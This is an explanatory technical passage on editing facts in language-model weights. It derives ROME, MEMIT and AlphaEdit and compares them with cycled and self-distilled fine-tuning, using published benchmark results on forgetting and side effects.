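Suppose the matrix $W$ already stores pairs with the keys $k_1, \dots, k_n$, and we want it to return exactly $v_{new}$ for $k_{new}$. The weight change $\Delta$ has to supply the whole residual $r$, so $\Delta k_{new} = r$. Many matrices satisfy this equation. ROME uses the one with the smallest total squared change in the outputs for the old keys:

$$\min_\Delta\ \tfrac12\sum_{i} \lVert \Delta k_i\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta k_{new} = r$$

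Meng and colleagues state the goal as minimising the error on the old pairs, and they assume that $W$ already minimises this error. Under that assumption, both problems have the same solution. The version above shows that the calculation needs the old keys but not the old values.

We can solve it with a Lagrange multiplier, a vector $\Lambda$ that enforces the constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to $\Delta$ to zero gives

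$$\Delta C = \Lambda k_{new}^\top, \qquad C = \sum_i k_i k_i^\top$$

The matrix $C$ records how heavily the old keys use each direction. Multiplying both sides by its inverse gives the form of the edit, and the constraint then fixes $\Lambda$:

$$\Delta = \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_{new})^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{r}{k_{new}^\top C^{-1} k_{new}}$$

Like every write so far, this is an outer product. Its effect on an old key is

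$$\Delta k_{old} = r\,\frac{k_{new}^\top C^{-1} k_{old}}{k_{new}^\top C^{-1} k_{new}}$$

If gradient descent trains on the new pair alone until the residual is zero, it changes the old output by the same expression without $C^{-1}$. As in recursive least squares, the inverse steers the update away from directions that old keys use heavily. It should also remove most of the overlap caused by a component that all keys share, because every old key adds to $C$ along that component's direction.

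### Finishing the two-key example

In the two-key example, the weights start at $(1, 0)$, the old key is $k_1 = (1, 0)$, and the residual for $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ is −1.6. With only one old key, $C$ has no inverse, so we add a small ridge term $\epsilon$ to each diagonal entry:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1+\epsilon & 0\\ 0 & \epsilon\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k_2 = \left(\frac{0.6}{1+\epsilon},\ \frac{0.8}{\epsilon}\right)$$

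As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the second number grows without limit and the first stays near 0.6, so the direction of the write approaches $(0, 1)$. The edit therefore makes the same change as recursive least squares, from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, -2)$ in one step, and the answer for $k_1$ stays exactly 1.

### When old keys use every direction

The edit could leave the answer for $k_1$ unchanged only because no old key had a component along the direction $(0, 1)$. Suppose the memory also stores a fact under the key $(0, 1)$, with the value 0. The weights $(1, 0)$ already return this value, but now no direction is free. The table shows how editing in the second fact affects the old answers.

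| Old keys counted in $C$ | Weights after the edit | Answer for (1, 0) (wanted: 1) | Answer for (0, 1) (wanted: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1), once each | (0.04, −1.28) | 0.04 | −1.28 |
| (1, 0) 100 times, (0, 1) once | (0.985, −1.989) | 0.985 | −1.989 |

In the first row, $C$ is the identity matrix, so the closed-form edit and the gradient write are identical. In the second row, the edit protects the heavily used key at the expense of the rarely used one. More generally, the smallest total squared change to the old outputs is

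$$\frac{\lVert r\rVert^2}{k_{new}^\top C^{-1}k_{new}}$$

This is zero only if part of the new key lies outside the directions that old keys use.

In a real model, the formula can't leave every old fact undisturbed. It requires inverting a matrix, $C$, and Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* that this takes at least as many independent keys as a key has numbers, which is 6,400 in GPT-2 XL and 16,384 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. If $C$ has an inverse, the old keys span every dimension, so any edit changes the output for some of them.

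Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, measured how large the disturbance is likely to be. They took the keys of 128 subjects in each of several models and calculated the fraction that multiplies $r$ in the formula for $\Delta k_{old}$. This fraction is an ordinary overlap between keys after "whitening" (multiplying each key by $C^{-1/2}$). Most values were close to zero, especially in larger models. In the last layer of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the angles between whitened keys clustered around 90 degrees, while those between the raw keys did not. Whitening itself causes part of this effect, since it spreads keys evenly over all directions.

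A few pairs still overlapped almost completely. In the first layer of GPT-J, the fraction was 1.00 for Vladimir Mayakovsky, a poet, and Vladimir Bukovsky, a dissident. An edit in that layer that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's. ROME normally edits middle layers, where the overlapping pairs may be different.

Reducing overlap can also stop an edit from reaching places where it should apply. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, used the same fraction to measure how much of an English edit reaches the key for the same fact in another language. In Llama 3.1 8B, the fraction peaked at about 0.4 for German and stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu.

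### Estimating the old keys

Nobody has a list of the keys a language model uses for its facts, so $C$ has to be estimated from a sample. Meng and colleagues ran random Wikipedia articles through the model and recorded 100,000 keys at the layer they wanted to edit, using every kind of token and not just the names of subjects. ROME's edit depends on the mix of keys but not on their total number, since multiplying $C$ by a constant leaves the edit unchanged. Directions that common words use get strong protection. An obscure town adds almost nothing to $C$, so its key is protected only to the extent that it lies along directions that other text uses. Rare facts, which probably have small margins already, may therefore get the least protection.

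Later work with related methods used a much larger sample of about 44 million tokens per layer, which took 36 hours to compute for GPT-J. Gupta and colleagues found that about 32,000 tokens, or two per dimension, gave nearly the same editing scores. Llama 2 7B needed about ten tokens per dimension. A rough estimate of $C$ may be good enough, but Gupta and colleagues didn't test whether the smaller samples protected the model's other abilities as well as the larger ones did.

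### Finding the new key and value

The key for a subject depends somewhat on the text before the name, so ROME averages the key over a few short random prefixes. Leaving out these prefixes lowered the overall editing score on GPT-2 XL from 89.2 to 86.1.

ROME writes the key-value pair in closed form but finds the value by gradient descent. It freezes all the weights and adjusts only the vector that the layer outputs at the end of the subject's name, until the model gives the wanted answer. A second term in the loss penalises changes in how the model completes "[subject] is a", so that the model still describes an island, for example, as an island. The search takes at most 20 steps, and a whole edit takes about two seconds.

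This search affects how much the edit changes old outputs, because each change is proportional to the residual. Making the new answer almost certain probably takes a larger residual than making it only slightly more likely than any other. In Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL, the new answer ended up on average 98 percentage points more probable than the original one.

### The 2022 comparison with fine-tuning

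To compare editing methods, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of false statements to insert into a model, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. They made one edit at a time and scored each in three ways:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the original one.
- The paraphrase score applies the same test to reworded prompts.
- The neighbourhood score is the share of prompts about related subjects for which the correct answer is still more probable than the new one. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, for example, the Louvre should stay there.

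"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" compared ROME with two kinds of fine-tuning. Both trained one feed-forward matrix on the new statement, and the second also limited how far each weight could move.

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| | Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| | Fine-tuning with a limit | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
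| | ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J | No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| | Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| | Fine-tuning with a limit | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| | ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

After plain fine-tuning, the model gave the new answer to most paraphrases, but also to many prompts about neighbouring facts. Limiting the weight changes protected the neighbouring facts, but the edit then failed on about half of the paraphrases. ROME did well on both, though it lost 3 to 4 points on neighbouring facts.

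Damage was much harder to see on unrelated facts. In a separate test with 10,000 questions from the zsRE dataset, GPT-2 XL correctly answered 24.2% of randomly chosen unrelated questions before editing, 23.2% after fine-tuning and 24.2% after ROME. The contrast with the neighbourhood scores fits the overlapping-keys explanation, although the two tests use different measures.

These are 2022 results for single edits to two models that are small and old by current standards. The fine-tuning baselines trained on only one statement, with no paraphrases or old facts mixed in. The comparison is good evidence that the direction of a write matters, but it doesn't establish that ROME beats fine-tuning designed to preserve old facts.

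### Other facts about the same subject

The neighbourhood prompts are all about other subjects. Facts about the edited subject are less protected, because the key represents the subject's name and not the question. When a prompt begins with "Pierre Curie", the model computes the key at the end of the name, before it processes the words that show whether the question is about his work, his wife or his birthplace. The formula can't separate facts that share a key, so they all receive the full change. After the edit about medicine, GPT-2 XL also wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine.

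Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, measured this kind of damage. After each edit, they asked the model other questions about the same subject and the same question about other subjects. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL still gave the correct answer a higher probability than the newly inserted answer.

| Method | Same subject, different question | Different subject, same question |
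|---|---|---|
| No edit | 85.6% | 79.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 51.3% | 40.8% |
| ROME | 21.8% | 77.2% |

ROME barely affected facts about other subjects, but it damaged other facts about the edited subject more than fine-tuning did. With ROME, GPT-J's score on same-subject questions fell from 80.4% to 6.8%. The loss term meant to preserve the subject's identity is evidently too weak to prevent this, and a better estimate of $C$ wouldn't help.

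### Editing a batch of facts

ROME's constraint allows only one new pair at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, replaced it with a penalty so that they could write thousands of pairs together. Their method is known as MEMIT. If the columns of $K_{new}$ and $V_{new}$ are the new keys and values, the residuals form a matrix $R = V_{new} - W K_{new}$, and MEMIT minimises

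$$\lVert \Delta K_{new} - R\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta k_{old}\rVert^2$$

The first term is the remaining error on the new pairs. The second is the average squared change in the outputs for old keys, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\Delta = R\,K_{new}^\top\,(C_0 + K_{new}K_{new}^\top)^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[k_{old}k_{old}^\top]$$

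A typical $\lambda$ is 15,000, which gives the old keys the same total weight as 15,000 new ones. The product $K_{new}K_{new}^\top$ accounts for overlap between keys in the batch, so the method solves for all the new facts jointly and none overwrites another simply by coming later.

For a single new pair, MEMIT changes the weights in the same direction as ROME but adds only a fraction $q/(1+q)$ of the residual, where $q = k_{new}^\top C_0^{-1}k_{new}$. If we use the $C$ from the second row of the earlier table as $C_0$, $q$ is 0.64 and the edit adds 39% of the residual. The answer for $(0, 1)$ then shifts by 0.78 instead of 1.99, but the memory returns −0.03 for the new key instead of −1. Raising $\lambda$ protects old facts more but stores new ones less completely.

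MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, such as six of GPT-J's 28, to keep the edit to each matrix small. It first finds the hidden state that the last of these layers should produce for each new fact, again by gradient descent. Then it edits the layers in order. With six layers, the first supplies a sixth of the difference between the current hidden state and the target, the second supplies a fifth of what is left, and so on. MEMIT runs the model again after each edit because changing one layer alters the keys that later layers receive.

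### Writing only in unused directions

A penalty allows some damage to old facts in exchange for storing new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to rule out this trade by confining the edit to directions that no old key uses. These directions make up the null space of $C$. If a unit vector $u$ has an eigenvalue of zero, then

$$u^\top C u = \sum_i (u^\top k_i)^2 = 0$$

so $u$ must be orthogonal to every old key. Collecting all such vectors as the columns of a matrix $U$ gives the projection $P = UU^\top$, which turns every old key into zero. Any change of the form $\Delta P$ therefore leaves the outputs for those keys exactly as they were, however large it is. AlphaEdit needs no penalty for old keys and solves for the new pairs within the null space:

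$$\Delta P = R\,K_{new}^\top P\,(K_{prev}K_{prev}^\top P + K_{new}K_{new}^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

Here $K_{prev}$ holds the keys of earlier edits, and the identity matrix $I$ comes from a penalty on the size of the change. In the two-key example, $P$ keeps only the second coordinate, so the edit can move the weights only along $(0, 1)$. With a very small size penalty, the edit also reaches $(1, -2)$.

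This exact guarantee needs $C$ to have a null space, whereas ROME needs a $C$ without one. In practice, eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01 as unused. Old keys can still have small components along these directions, so the edit changes their outputs slightly. The choice of cut-off is therefore a trade-off between preserving old facts and storing new ones. If both old keys in the earlier example count as used, $P$ is zero and no edit is possible.

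Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, add that the guarantee is based on a fixed sample of old keys. It covers an old fact outside the sample only if that fact's key lies within the directions spanned by the sampled keys. They confirmed that the method works at the scale of the original tests but found that it deteriorated after about 5,000 edits.

### Protecting earlier edits

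Applying ROME repeatedly leaves the same gap. The usual implementation computes $C$ once, from the unedited model, so $C$ leaves out the keys of facts added later. Hu and colleagues worked out that each new edit shifts the output for an earlier one by the new edit's residual times the whitened overlap of their keys, and that the oldest edits accumulate the most interference.

An example in three dimensions shows the problem. Let $k_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ be the original key, with the value 1. We first edit in $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ with the value −1, then $k_3 = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$ with the value 1. The ridge term is again very small.

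| Stage | Weights | Answer for $k_1$ (wanted: 1) | Answer for $k_2$ (wanted: −1) | Answer for $k_3$ (wanted: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first edit | (1, −2, 0) | 1 | −1 | −1.2 |
| Second edit, $C$ contains only $k_1$ | (1, −0.68, 1.76) | 1 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Second edit, $C$ contains $k_1$ and $k_2$ | (1, −2, 2.75) | 1 | −1 | 1 |

With the outdated $C$, the second edit protects the original fact perfectly but almost erases the first edit. The third key doesn't overlap with $k_1$, so $C^{-1}$ only rescales it and the edit is the same as a gradient write. An outdated $C$ is especially risky because it pushes each edit towards directions that the original keys rarely use, where earlier edits have also written.

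The remedy is to add $k_2k_2^\top$ to $C$ after the first edit. Fang and colleagues' version of MEMIT for sequential edits does this by including $K_{prev}K_{prev}^\top$ in the inverse. AlphaEdit uses the same term, so it penalizes changes to earlier edits but doesn't guarantee that they are preserved. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (Sun, Qu and colleagues, 2025) goes further by adding the edited keys to the covariance after every batch and recomputing the projection. Each independent key that the projection protects removes one dimension from the null space, so later edits have less and less room.

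Protecting earlier edits also makes them harder to correct. If a company changes its chief executive twice, the second edit has the same key as the first. With one copy of that key in $K_{prev}$, AlphaEdit supplies at most half of the new residual, because it penalizes changing the old output as heavily as missing the new one. A projection that fully protects the key would block the correction. The developer would first have to subtract that key's outer product from the stored sum, and would need a record of which edits are out of date to do so.

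## After thousands of updates, which keeps more facts, editing or fine-tuning?

As a model is kept up to date with a long stream of new facts, it may forget earlier updates, change answers that nobody meant to change, or get worse at general tasks such as translation and arithmetic. Few studies measure all three problems, and whether editing or fine-tuning works better depends largely on which ones a study measures and on whether training can return to earlier facts.

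### Gradual loss, then sudden collapse

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) made 1,000 ROME edits in a row to both GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. Each edit inserted a false statement from CounterFact about a different subject. About every ten edits, they counted how many earlier edits the model had forgotten and tested it on four language tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive.

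At first, nearly every new edit worked, but the model slowly forgot earlier ones and its answers about neighbouring subjects got worse. Then, after 100 to 1,000 edits, a single edit made the model lose almost all its earlier edits and fail the language tasks, and new edits soon stopped working. Gupta and colleagues called these "disabling edits". The same facts also badly damaged a fresh copy of the model when they were edited in first. On average, disabling edits moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits.

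MEMIT lasted longer than ROME. On GPT-J, it forgot roughly a third as many earlier edits, and it began to collapse after about 1,400 edits. The edit that triggered the collapse did no harm when made first, so the damage must have built up over the sequence. In this test MEMIT wrote one fact at a time, although Meng and colleagues had designed it to write thousands together.

Fine-tuning appeared to be worse than either editing method. The researchers trained the layer that ROME edits on one fact after another and limited how far its weights could move. The model forgot so quickly that it retained only a handful of earlier facts at any time, though it did not collapse suddenly.

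### A mistake in ROME's code

ROME's sudden collapse turned out to be mostly a programming error. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the published code mixed two versions of the new key. One was the key $k$ from the plain prompt. The other was $\bar k$, the average over several random prefixes, which the method was supposed to use throughout. The code computed

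$$\Delta = (v_{new} - Wk)\,\frac{\bar k^\top C^{-1}}{\bar k^\top C^{-1} k}$$

With a single key, the denominator is a squared length and always positive, but with two different keys it is an overlap, which can be close to zero and make the edit very large. Suppose $C$ is the identity matrix, $\bar k = (1, 0)$ and $k = (0.01, 1)$. The overlap is 0.01, so the edit adds 100 times the residual along $(1, 0)$. The memory returns the right value for $k$, but its output for an old key at $(1, 0)$ changes by 100 times the residual. This would explain how a disabling edit could store its own fact and still ruin the model.

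The repaired version, r-ROME, uses the averaged key everywhere. The table compares the two versions on GPT-J after 5,000 CounterFact edits in a row. The last row shows the average result when each edit starts from a fresh copy of the model.

| Version | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, edits in a row | 62.4% | 59.1% | 52.1% |
| r-ROME, edits in a row | 97.9% | 96.2% | 59.5% |
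| r-ROME, fresh copy each time | 99.7% | 99.1% | 80.6% |

The repair preserved the edited facts but did not protect related facts well. A model that ranked the correct answer and the inserted one at random would get a neighbourhood score of about 50%, so 59.5% is a poor result. Performance on the language tasks still declined over long sequences of edits, which *Rebuilding ROME* describes as an inherent limitation of the method. We would expect this gradual loss when $C$ leaves out the keys of earlier edits.

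### One fact at a time, or all of them in turn

Yang, Tang and colleagues argue in *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) that editing researchers had tested fine-tuning unfairly. Because edits are supposed to arrive one at a time, researchers usually trained the model on each fact until it had memorised that fact, and never returned to earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole dataset several times, which is also how a linear memory recovers from a damaging first pass.

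To isolate the effect of training order, the experiment changed only that order and still updated the weights on one example at a time. Each model learned 1,000 facts from the ZsRE dataset. General ability is the average score on benchmarks that include school mathematics, exam questions and translation.

| Model | New facts recalled: one at a time | New facts recalled: cycling | General ability: unedited | General ability: one at a time | General ability: cycling |
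|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.3% | 99.7% | 57.3 | 28.3 | 39.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 41.1% | 100.0% | 44.8 | 18.1 | 15.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.7% | 99.8% | 58.5 | 25.4 | 34.3 |

They also divided the 1,000 facts into fifths and tracked how well Llama 3 recalled each group. At the end of the one-at-a-time run, the model recalled 51% of the first fifth, 71% of the second, 76% of the third, 86% of the fourth and 96% of the last. It had learned the early facts well, so it lost them to overwriting rather than failing to learn them. With cycling, recall of every group ended at 97% or higher.

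Cycling didn't make every kind of fine-tuning work. A variant that trained only on the last token of each answer and another that allowed very few weights to change both scored close to zero in either order. A model can also recall every new fact and still be badly damaged. In the table, Mistral reached 100% recall with cycling, but its general ability fell to about a third of its original level. Computing each update from a batch of facts instead of a single fact prevented much of this damage, probably because the average of many gradients is less erratic than a single one.

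### Localised fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues then looked for the best weights to train. They tried 160 options in Llama 3, training either the whole layer or one of four parts of it in each of the 32 layers. Nearly every option could store the new facts, which supports the view that facts aren't stored in one fixed place. The choice mattered more for paraphrases and general ability. Training more of a layer helped the model answer reworded questions, while training a single feed-forward matrix did less harm to its other skills. They chose $W_2$ in layer 22, the same kind of matrix that ROME edits.

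Their method, LocFT-BF, combines this choice with cycling and batches. They compared it with several editors on 3,000 facts from WikiBigEdit, a collection of questions about real changes to the Wikidata database. They left out every question that any of their models could already answer. The editors included RLEdit, which trains a second network to produce the weight changes, and UltraEdit, which computes them in closed form from gradients.

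| Method | Llama 3 8B: new facts | Reworded | General ability | Mistral 7B: new facts | Reworded | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | – | 57.3 | – | – | 44.8 |
| MEMIT | 10.8% | 10.8% | 23.6 | 12.5% | 10.1% | 18.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.7% | 51.2% | 54.1 | 3.4% | 3.6% | 14.7 |
| RLEdit | 71.1% | 63.3% | 57.3 | 60.8% | 46.5% | 36.2 |
| UltraEdit | 72.7% | 65.4% | 58.0 | 33.9% | 27.0% | 25.4 |
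| LocFT-BF | 98.9% | 73.8% | 56.9 | 98.9% | 75.0% | 42.4 |

LocFT-BF recalled the most new facts on every model and dataset tested. It led less consistently on reworded questions. On Qwen 2.5, UltraEdit answered 59.2% of them correctly and LocFT-BF 53.3%.

The gap widened with more facts. With 100,000 ZsRE facts, LocFT-BF still had near-perfect recall on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 and preserved their general ability. RLEdit and UltraEdit did increasing damage beyond 20,000 facts. A Qwen 2.5 model with 72 billion parameters recalled 99.8% of 100,000 facts but answered only 57.6% of reworded questions. Its general ability fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

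### What cycling requires

LocFT-BF has an advantage over the editors because it trains on all the facts together, while they received the facts in batches and couldn't return to earlier ones. Yang and colleagues suggest adding each new fact to the stored collection and fine-tuning again, either right away or after saving up a small batch. This requires a record of every past edit, whereas AlphaEdit needs only a running sum computed from the earlier keys.

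The extra computation depends on how often the model must be updated. LocFT-BF took 0.27 seconds per fact for 3,000 ZsRE facts on Llama 3, or about 14 minutes in total. If each round started over and took time in proportion to the number of facts, retraining after every new fact would take about two weeks in total, while retraining after every 100 would take three and a half hours. That is a modest amount of computation for a developer who updates a model weekly and has kept the old edits.

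Editing looks much better when neither method can revisit old facts. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, ran both kinds of fine-tuning and several editors on the same 3,000 facts. They also measured locality, the share of the model's predictions on unrelated prompts that stayed the same after editing. These are the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Method | Returns to earlier facts? | CounterFact: new facts | CounterFact: unrelated predictions kept | ZsRE: new facts | ZsRE: unrelated predictions kept |
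|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, one fact at a time | No | 0.7% | 0.7% | 48.8% | 8.1% |
| AlphaEdit | No | 80.3% | 15.8% | 83.4% | 36.1% |
| UltraEdit | No | 35.9% | 6.4% | 63.5% | 35.2% |
| LocFT-BF | Yes | 99.8% | 1.9% | 99.9% | 51.2% |
| KLOD | Yes | 99.7% | 44.8% | 99.9% | 86.5% |

When old facts were not revisited, AlphaEdit did far better than fine-tuning, as the theory of closed-form editing predicts. But this advantage depends on the model. Qwen 2.5 edited with AlphaEdit recalled none of the CounterFact edits.

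### Facts that nobody meant to change

The table shows a serious weakness in LocFT-BF. On CounterFact, it stored nearly all the new facts but left fewer than 2% of the model's predictions on unrelated prompts unchanged. Yang and colleagues replaced this kind of test with general benchmarks, which they considered a more direct check for side effects. But after editing, a model can apparently still solve mathematics problems and translate German even though its answers to many factual questions have changed.

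Locality drops with any change in the top prediction, even from one wrong answer to another, so 2% locality doesn't mean the model lost 98% of its facts. CounterFact is also an extreme test because its edits are false statements to which the model initially assigns low probability, and its unrelated prompts are about similar subjects. But locality was only 51% even on ZsRE, where the unrelated questions are less closely tied to the edits.

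Studies also disagree about whether localised fine-tuning preserves general ability. Yang and colleagues found that Llama 3's general ability score barely changed after LocFT-BF on CounterFact, going from 57.3 to 57.1. Jeong and colleagues used the same layer and number of facts, but found that the score fell from 62.1 to 41.9. Neither paper explains the difference, so the claim that localised fine-tuning leaves other skills intact needs more replication.

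KLOD is meant to fix the side effects. It also cycles through all the facts, but it stops raising a new answer's probability once it reaches 85%. It penalises changes in the relative probabilities of the other possible answers and in the model's predictions earlier in the prompt. Almost all the gain came from these penalties, since the stopping rule alone raised CounterFact locality only from 1.9% to 2.0%. However, on Llama 3, KLOD was less accurate than LocFT-BF on CounterFact's reworded prompts (47.4% compared with 55.8%).

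After 150,000 ZsRE edits, KLOD still recalled around 90% of the new facts and preserved about 60% of unrelated predictions. LocFT-BF preserved about 30% and UltraEdit about 10%. This is the strongest result for fine-tuning because it covers both new facts and unrelated predictions.

Editing can still work better than fine-tuning when the number of facts is small. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared a version of MEMIT with constrained fine-tuning on 500 CounterFact edits, in a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Both methods preserved unrelated knowledge about equally well, but editing carried over to paraphrases substantially better.

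### Half a million changes to Wikidata

Datasets of invented or altered facts may be a poor guide to real updates, which include obscure details as well as news. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) built the WikiBigEdit dataset by comparing Wikidata snapshots from February to July 2024. It has 506,035 question-answer pairs in eight consecutive groups. Before any updates, the language models they tested couldn't answer about 82% of the questions.

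ROME, r-ROME and MEMIT all broke down within the first few hundred updates on Llama 2 7B. The repair that let r-ROME make 5,000 edits to GPT-J evidently did not prevent the breakdown here. WISE, an editor that stores changes in separate copies of the weights, did not collapse, but by 10,000 updates its accuracy had fallen back to that of the original model.

Ordinary fine-tuning did better than editing. The researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that are added to them. They made ten passes through each group of facts but didn't return to earlier groups. This worked well for roughly the first 100,000 updates, but accuracy then fell to or below its starting level. Averaging the new LoRA weights with the previous ones after each group slowed learning at first but largely prevented forgetting. Past 100,000 updates, this version did better than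 plain LoRA and all the editing methods.

The most accurate method looked up the two most similar stored questions and added them, with their answers, to the prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged. It was nearly perfect on the original questions and 79% accurate on rewordings, but it could double the response time and rarely helped with questions that combined two facts.

### Newer editors last longer

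Thede and colleagues tested editors from 2022 to 2024, and later ones are much more robust. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports an editor that made all 20,877 CounterFact edits without collapsing, while models edited with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two other methods fell to near zero on language tasks within about 4,000 edits. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) uses a form of recursive least squares, which preserved general ability better than MEMIT, ROME and fine-tuning over 10,000 edits. *HiEdit* (2026) used the strictest schedule, 8,000 edits with one fact each, and retained about 11% more of its earlier edits than RLEdit.

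Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test in *More Edits, More Stable*. Their editor, StableEdit, which extends UltraEdit, wrote 500,000 WikiBigEdit facts in batches of 100 without revisiting earlier ones.

| Model | Edited facts: before | Edited facts: after | Unrelated facts: before | Unrelated facts: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.9% | 72.4% | 38.9% | 53.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.1% | 74.5% | 41.6% | 56.5% |
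| GPT-J | 30.0% | 71.5% | 32.6% | 52.8% |

This is the strongest result for editing. Accuracy on unrelated facts even rose, perhaps because the model learned how to answer this kind of question. But overall accuracy could have risen even if the model forgot some facts it knew before.

StableEdit computes the gradient for each new fact, subtracts a running average of the gradients from all edits so far and rescales the result. It then solves a least-squares problem to find the weight change. Ma and colleagues argue that subtracting the average removes a component that all the edits share, much like the common shift in fine-tuning. The average becomes more accurate as edits accumulate, which would explain their finding that early edits make later ones more successful.

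Their evidence for this mechanism is weaker than it first appears. When they removed the normalisation on Mistral, recall after 20,000 edits fell from 78.9% to 39.1%, which they call a dramatic collapse. But the unedited model also scored 39.1%, and the two models had almost the same accuracy on unrelated facts. Without normalisation, the editor seems to have written almost nothing to the model, so this comparison can't show that normalisation protects old facts from interference.

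A long sequence of edits may also have to survive ordinary training afterwards. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that fine-tuning an edited model on unrelated data usually weakened the edits. It suggests that edits made with AlphaEdit are especially vulnerable because they occupy directions that existing knowledge doesn't use, so later training can overwrite them without raising the loss on its own data. In a linear memory, this overwriting would happen only if the later data had keys along those directions.

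The best results for editing and fine-tuning come from different tests. Ma and colleagues compared StableEdit with an older form of fine-tuning instead of cycling. The older form scored 13% on Llama 3 after 17,000 WikiBigEdit facts. Yang and colleagues tested cycling on only 3,000 of those facts. The two groups' scores for the same editor also differ. Mistral edited with UltraEdit recalled 34% of 3,000 facts in Yang's test and 76% of 17,000 in Ma's. The groups used different versions of Mistral, and Yang's test excluded facts the models already knew and made the model write out each answer unaided. A fair comparison would test StableEdit and KLOD on the same 500,000 facts with the same scoring, and run KLOD both with and without access to the earlier facts.

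## Which changes to fine-tuning preserve old facts?

Cycling through a list of new facts lets a model keep all of them, but no developer can cycle through everything a model learned in pretraining. Researchers have instead tried to preserve old facts by penalising changes in the model's outputs, limiting which weights a new fact can change, and mixing old text, or a substitute for it, into the training data.

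### Penalising changes in the outputs

The best remedy in the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues was self-distillation, in which an earlier copy of the model acts as a teacher for the later one. They first trained the small Qwen model for one pass on the 8,000 known facts alone, so that it learned the question format. They froze a copy of this model as the teacher and continued training on the known and new facts together, with the loss

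$$L = L_{task} + \lambda\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}(q_\tau\,\|\,p_\tau), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_j q_j \log\frac{q_j}{p_j}$$

$L_{task}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, and $q$ and $p$ are the next-token probabilities of the teacher and the model being trained, respectively. The KL divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ are equal and grows as they become more different. $\lambda$, here 1, sets the strength of the penalty. The temperature $\tau$, here 0.5, divides all scores before the softmax.

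With the penalty, accuracy on held-out old facts ended at 90.8%, about 2 points below its peak, compared with a 15-point fall in ordinary fine-tuning. The model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% in ordinary fine-tuning. In the two larger models, accuracy on old facts ended at about 95% with the penalty and 85% without it. The small model's accuracy on maybe-known facts fell from 64% to about 58% with the penalty and to 43% without it, but the penalty made no real difference to its accuracy on weakly known facts.

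It may seem odd that this works, because the penalty also applies to the new questions, and the teacher doesn't know their answers. The two terms reach a compromise. At a temperature of 1, the loss on a single question is lowest when

$$p = \frac{y + \lambda q}{1+\lambda}$$

where $y$ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for all others. Suppose the teacher gives Italy a probability of 0.8 for Bergadena and Greece 0.05. With $\lambda = 1$, training settles at 0.525 for Greece and 0.4 for Italy. Greece ranks first, and the writes stop there. Ordinary training would push Greece to 99% and beyond. To reach 99%, Greece's score has to gain about 7.5 on Italy's, compared with 3.0 under the penalty. In a linear memory, a city whose key overlaps Bergadena's by 0.5 would see half of each change, so Italy's lead over Greece for that city would shrink by 1.5 instead of 3.8. (At the temperature of 0.5 the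 penalty pulls less hard, and Greece ends up further ahead.)

Kaplan and colleagues also tested which part of the output the penalty needs to cover, using 10,000 invented places with realistic names. When it covered only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position, or 0.05% of the vocabulary, accuracy on old facts fell by about 3 points, as with the full penalty. With 76 random tokens, it fell by about 10 points, as in ordinary fine-tuning. The most likely tokens hold over 90% of the teacher's probability and presumably include the countries that could replace the correct one as the model's answer, while a random sample would rarely include any country.

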